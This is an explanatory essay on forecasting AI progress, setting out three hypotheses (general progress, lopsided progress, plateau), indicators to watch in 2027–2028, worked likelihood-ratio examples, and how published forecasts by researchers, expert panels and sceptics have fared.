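At least six things to watch in 2027 and 2028 could help show whether progress is continuing or has reached a plateau, because the rival views imply different results for each. Some could do this long before the unemployment rate does. Another year of output and employment figures like those of 2026 wouldn't resolve much of the disagreement.

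### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Under *general progress*, AI improves at open-ended work about as fast as at verifiable tasks, though from a lower starting point, and by the end of 2028 some large employers have ordinary professional jobs done entirely by AI.

Under *lopsided progress*, the time horizon on verifiable tasks still doubles at least every six months, but the length of open-ended work that experts will accept from AI takes more than a year to double. AI then replaces people at verifiable tasks and assists them with the rest.

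Under a *plateau*, both kinds of progress slow down, and by 2028 even the horizon on verifiable tasks takes more than a year to double. The cause might be a shortage of money or chips, or training methods that yield little further improvement.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but without them almost any result could fit all three hypotheses. The predictions in the table follow from these definitions, and no forecaster has endorsed this exact list.

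| What to watch in 2027–2028 | General progress | Lopsided progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on new tests, written after the model's training | Rise quickly in most fields | Rise quickly only where a program can check the answer | Barely rise, even if scores on old tests do |
| Experts' blind verdicts on open-ended work | AI matches professionals in several unrelated fields | AI improves but stays clearly behind | No clear gain since late 2026 |
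| Cost per accepted result | Falls several-fold a year in most office work | Falls that fast only for checkable work | Falls for work AI could already do, while the rest stays out of reach |
| Share of work that goes out with no human review | Rises even where mistakes are expensive | Rises in programming and similar work | Levels off |
| Employment and pay in the most exposed occupations | Fall for experienced staff as well as beginners | Fall for beginners, hold or rise for experienced staff | The gap for young workers stops growing |
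| Progress when no new training method appears | Continues at nearly the same speed | Continues on checkable tasks | Slows within about a year |

### Measuring the six things

A new test is useful only if models can't have practised on it, and questions about future events always meet that condition. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well. The bots scored −8.9 in late 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

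This result slightly supports general progress, because forecasting takes judgment. But every forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, so developers can train models on old questions in a way they can't for tasks like choosing research directions. Short trends in these scores can also mislead. In mid-2025, the bots had fallen further behind for two quarters in a row, and anyone who called that a plateau would have been wrong within a year.

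The price of running a model is a poor guide to the cost per accepted result. If each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *r*, and the employer accepts a share *p* of the attempts, an accepted result costs

(*a* + *r*)/*p*

Suppose an AI attempt at a task costs $10, a person's review costs $50 and half of the attempts are acceptable. Each accepted result then costs $120. If AI becomes a hundred times cheaper, that cost falls only to about $100. If a program checks each attempt for 10 cents instead, the same price cut lowers the cost from $20.20 to 40 cents. Cheaper models therefore greatly reduce the cost of work that a program can check, but open-ended work gets much cheaper only when employers accept more of it or stop checking it.

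Software companies such as the one that He and colleagues studied already have figures on human review. Similar figures from law or accounting firms would be better evidence of whether progress is general.

Someone who tracks only employment or only pay could miss AI's effect, because the same AI could mainly reduce one or the other depending on how quickly pay adjusts. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), employment in office and professional occupations falls by only 1.3% by 2030 if pay adjusts at once, but pay ends up 42% lower than it would be without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, employment falls by 28.5% and pay ends up about 3% higher.

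The last row of the table matters most to people who explain the record as a stack of S-curves. If growth continued at the same rate through 2028 without a new invention comparable to reasoning models, that explanation would be hard to defend. But companies keep their methods secret, and after any improvement somebody can attribute it to a new method. Observers would have to agree in advance on what counts as a comparable invention.

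### How much a result should change someone's mind

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if hypothesis A is true divided by its probability if hypothesis B is true. Multiplying the odds of A against B by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if A)/P(observation if B)

If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, however impressive the observation is. All the percentages in the following example are illustrative.

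| Observation during 2027 | If progress is general | If it is lopsided | If there is a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sets another benchmark record | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| In four unrelated professions, experts judging blind accept AI's work as often as a colleague's | 50% | 10% | 2% |

A benchmark record is likely even in a plateau, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and companies train for them. Someone who starts with a third on each hypothesis and then sees a record should move to 35% for general progress, 35% for lopsided progress and 30% for a plateau. The probability of a record is 0.98 under general progress and 0.97 under lopsided progress, a ratio of 1.01, so seeing one is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers or mostly assist them. Ten records would be stronger evidence against a plateau if they were independent, but one strong model can set all ten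 in a week.

If experts judging blind accept AI's work, the same person should move to 81%, 16% and 3%, where the last figure is the probability of a plateau. If the year ends without that happening, the figures become 21%, 38% and 41%. A whole year with no benchmark record would be just as informative. The chance of such a year is 2%, 3% and 15% under the three possibilities, so seeing one would raise the probability of a plateau from a third to 75%.

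A surprise of this kind came in November 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic implied that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase in speed, or about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues report that even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by then below 4%. They concluded that their models had been too conservative.

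But a surprising measurement can also be wrong. A reader might accept the 4% and think METR would report such an acceleration 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. That reader should now put the probability of the acceleration at 27% (0.036/0.132). If METR would report one by mistake only 2% of the time, the probability is 65%. Because so much of METR's evidence is unpublished, outsiders have little basis for choosing between those error rates.

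### Forecasts that have come due

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, forecast in September 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. He was right at 50% reliability but wrong at 80%. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May as 3 hours and 6 minutes. Schrittwieser was extending METR's 50% trend, so his forecast counts as correct, but an employer who heard "full working days" would probably have expected the models to succeed more than half the time.

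Schrittwieser also forecast that at least one model would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026. GPT-5.4's score in March met that forecast early on GDPval, but with less than a month left it looks false for open-ended work, since models still fall short at designing tests and carrying out research. His two forecasts predicted test scores well, which neither strengthens nor weakens step 4 of the argument.

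The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since graded it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that most of the quantitative measures progressed more slowly than predicted in 2025, at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, instead of within 2027. However, in November the group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

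Expert panels have erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview nearly reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed.

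The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability is 2030, and the superforecasters' is 2028. November's 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability would be about seven hours at 80% reliability if it shrank by the same proportion as GPT-5's did. An eight-hour horizon may therefore be reached years before either group's median date.

People's most famous forecasts have done worse. In September, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website by AI Forecast Ledger, counted one success among five settled predictions. The successful prediction was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters,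 but the fact that the one success concerned a verifiable task is suggestive.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Lifland and colleagues all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent improvement in *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that people report from using AI gives mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to the simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

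These methods agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely heavily on METR's report and on what AI companies say about themselves. The group's dates have also moved a lot. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the automation of programming, an earlier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The current forecast could easily be off by a year or more.

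In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also explain why they rely less on time horizons than they used to. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. They subtract 1 first, because a factor of 1 means AI makes no difference. Going from a twofold to an elevenfold speed-up therefore counts as going from 1 to 10, or 3.3 doublings.

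Others revised their forecasts after the same METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon. These revisions show that well-informed people found the report persuasive, but they add no separate evidence.

Dario Amodei forecasts that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be lost by 2030. If those jobs make up a quarter of office employment (an invented figure), losing half of them would cut office employment by 12.5%. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for management, professional, sales and office workers in the United States give an idea of how drastic that would be.

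| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks in the economy that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Office employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Office pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and think none can be ruled out yet. Almost all the economic difference between them comes after 2027, but AI use should differ sooner. The model starts in mid-2026 with AI able to help with 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. On the paper's growth curves, that share reaches about 2.2%, 3.9% or 7.5% by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario. A good survey of how much work people do with AI could therefore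 indicate which scenario is unfolding while employment still looks much the same in all of them.

The model leaves out advances in robotics and assumes that AI has only a small effect on the speed of research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated the effects already visible.

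The expert panel is much more cautious about AI that could do nearly all office work. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, the experts' overall median is closer to 2057.

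The panel answered before most of 2026's mathematical results and before METR's report on Anthropic. Its definition is also strict, since a system that failed in a single occupation wouldn't count even if it had replaced most accountants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios for how widely people use AI, although an hour of AI-assisted work is not the same as a task that AI does alone.

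### The sceptics' forecasts

Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society. They think institutions determine how fast this happens and need serious reform. They reject the common view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, which they find among AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also reject the common view that today's professions and institutions should be treated as fixed and technology made to fit around them.

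Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether simulations or different rules could make testing faster. On this view, when AI replaces people depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet.

This position combines lopsided progress with slow adoption, and it could survive even if progress stopped being lopsided. Suppose experts judging blind begin to accept AI's open-ended work, but employers keep reviewing it and employment hardly changes. AI's ability would then be general while replacement stayed slow. None of the three hypotheses covers that combination, and Kapoor and colleagues would have predicted it best. A rapid shift of business to new companies with very few employees would count against their view, because a new company has no old procedures to reform.

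Other sceptics made more specific claims in the spring of 2025. As signs of a slowdown, they cited the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4, and low scores on a set of unseen mathematics problems, where the best model got 25% and the rest under 5%. They also said they knew of no case in which a language model had greatly accelerated any part of science. A few months later, models solved five of the six olympiad problems, and mathematical results in 2026 refuted the claim about science.

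The same sceptics were more accurate about work and adoption. They worried that AI researchers had rarely checked whether benchmarks predict performance on other tasks, as psychologists do with intelligence tests before relying on them. Later comparisons with real work confirmed that worry. Sceptics also cited the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had changed Danish workers' pay and hours by less than 1%. The effects on employed people are still small.

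They also had a good objection to a popular calculation that multiplies the growth in computing power by the growth in algorithmic efficiency to get 25-fold yearly growth in AI's research labour, then compares this with growth of about 4% in the number of human researchers. The calculation treats every improvement in AI's equipment as extra workers but counts only the number of human researchers, even though their equipment also improves every year.

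### Which forecasts could fail

A forecast is most useful if its author says what result would refute it. Few of these do so fully.

| Forecast | Due | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser: AI matches experts in many industries | End of 2026 | Unclear, because he named neither the industries nor a pass mark |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | A leading company that would still prefer the best human researchers, unless there has been a deliberate slowdown |
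| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs | 2030 | Nothing, strictly, because he said only that AI "could" do this |
| Korinek and colleagues: three scenarios | 2030 | Each has definite figures, but the set as a whole makes no prediction |
| Forecasting Research Institute: even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability | 2030 | A METR measurement settles when it happens, though an early or late date wouldn't refute one median |
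| Kapoor and colleagues: institutions set the pace | No date | They name no result |

The exemption for a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but it could make it impossible to judge whether the 2027 forecast was right. Outsiders also can't see which researchers a company would prefer to keep. The yearly gain on Anthropic's internal capability index is easier to follow. It rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A return to 15 points during 2027 would weaken the main evidence for the forecast long before the deadline.

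Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep giving improved agents open-ended research projects and having experts review the papers. If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, agents should be writing papers that pass these reviews well before the end of that year. If progress is lopsided, most papers should still fail.
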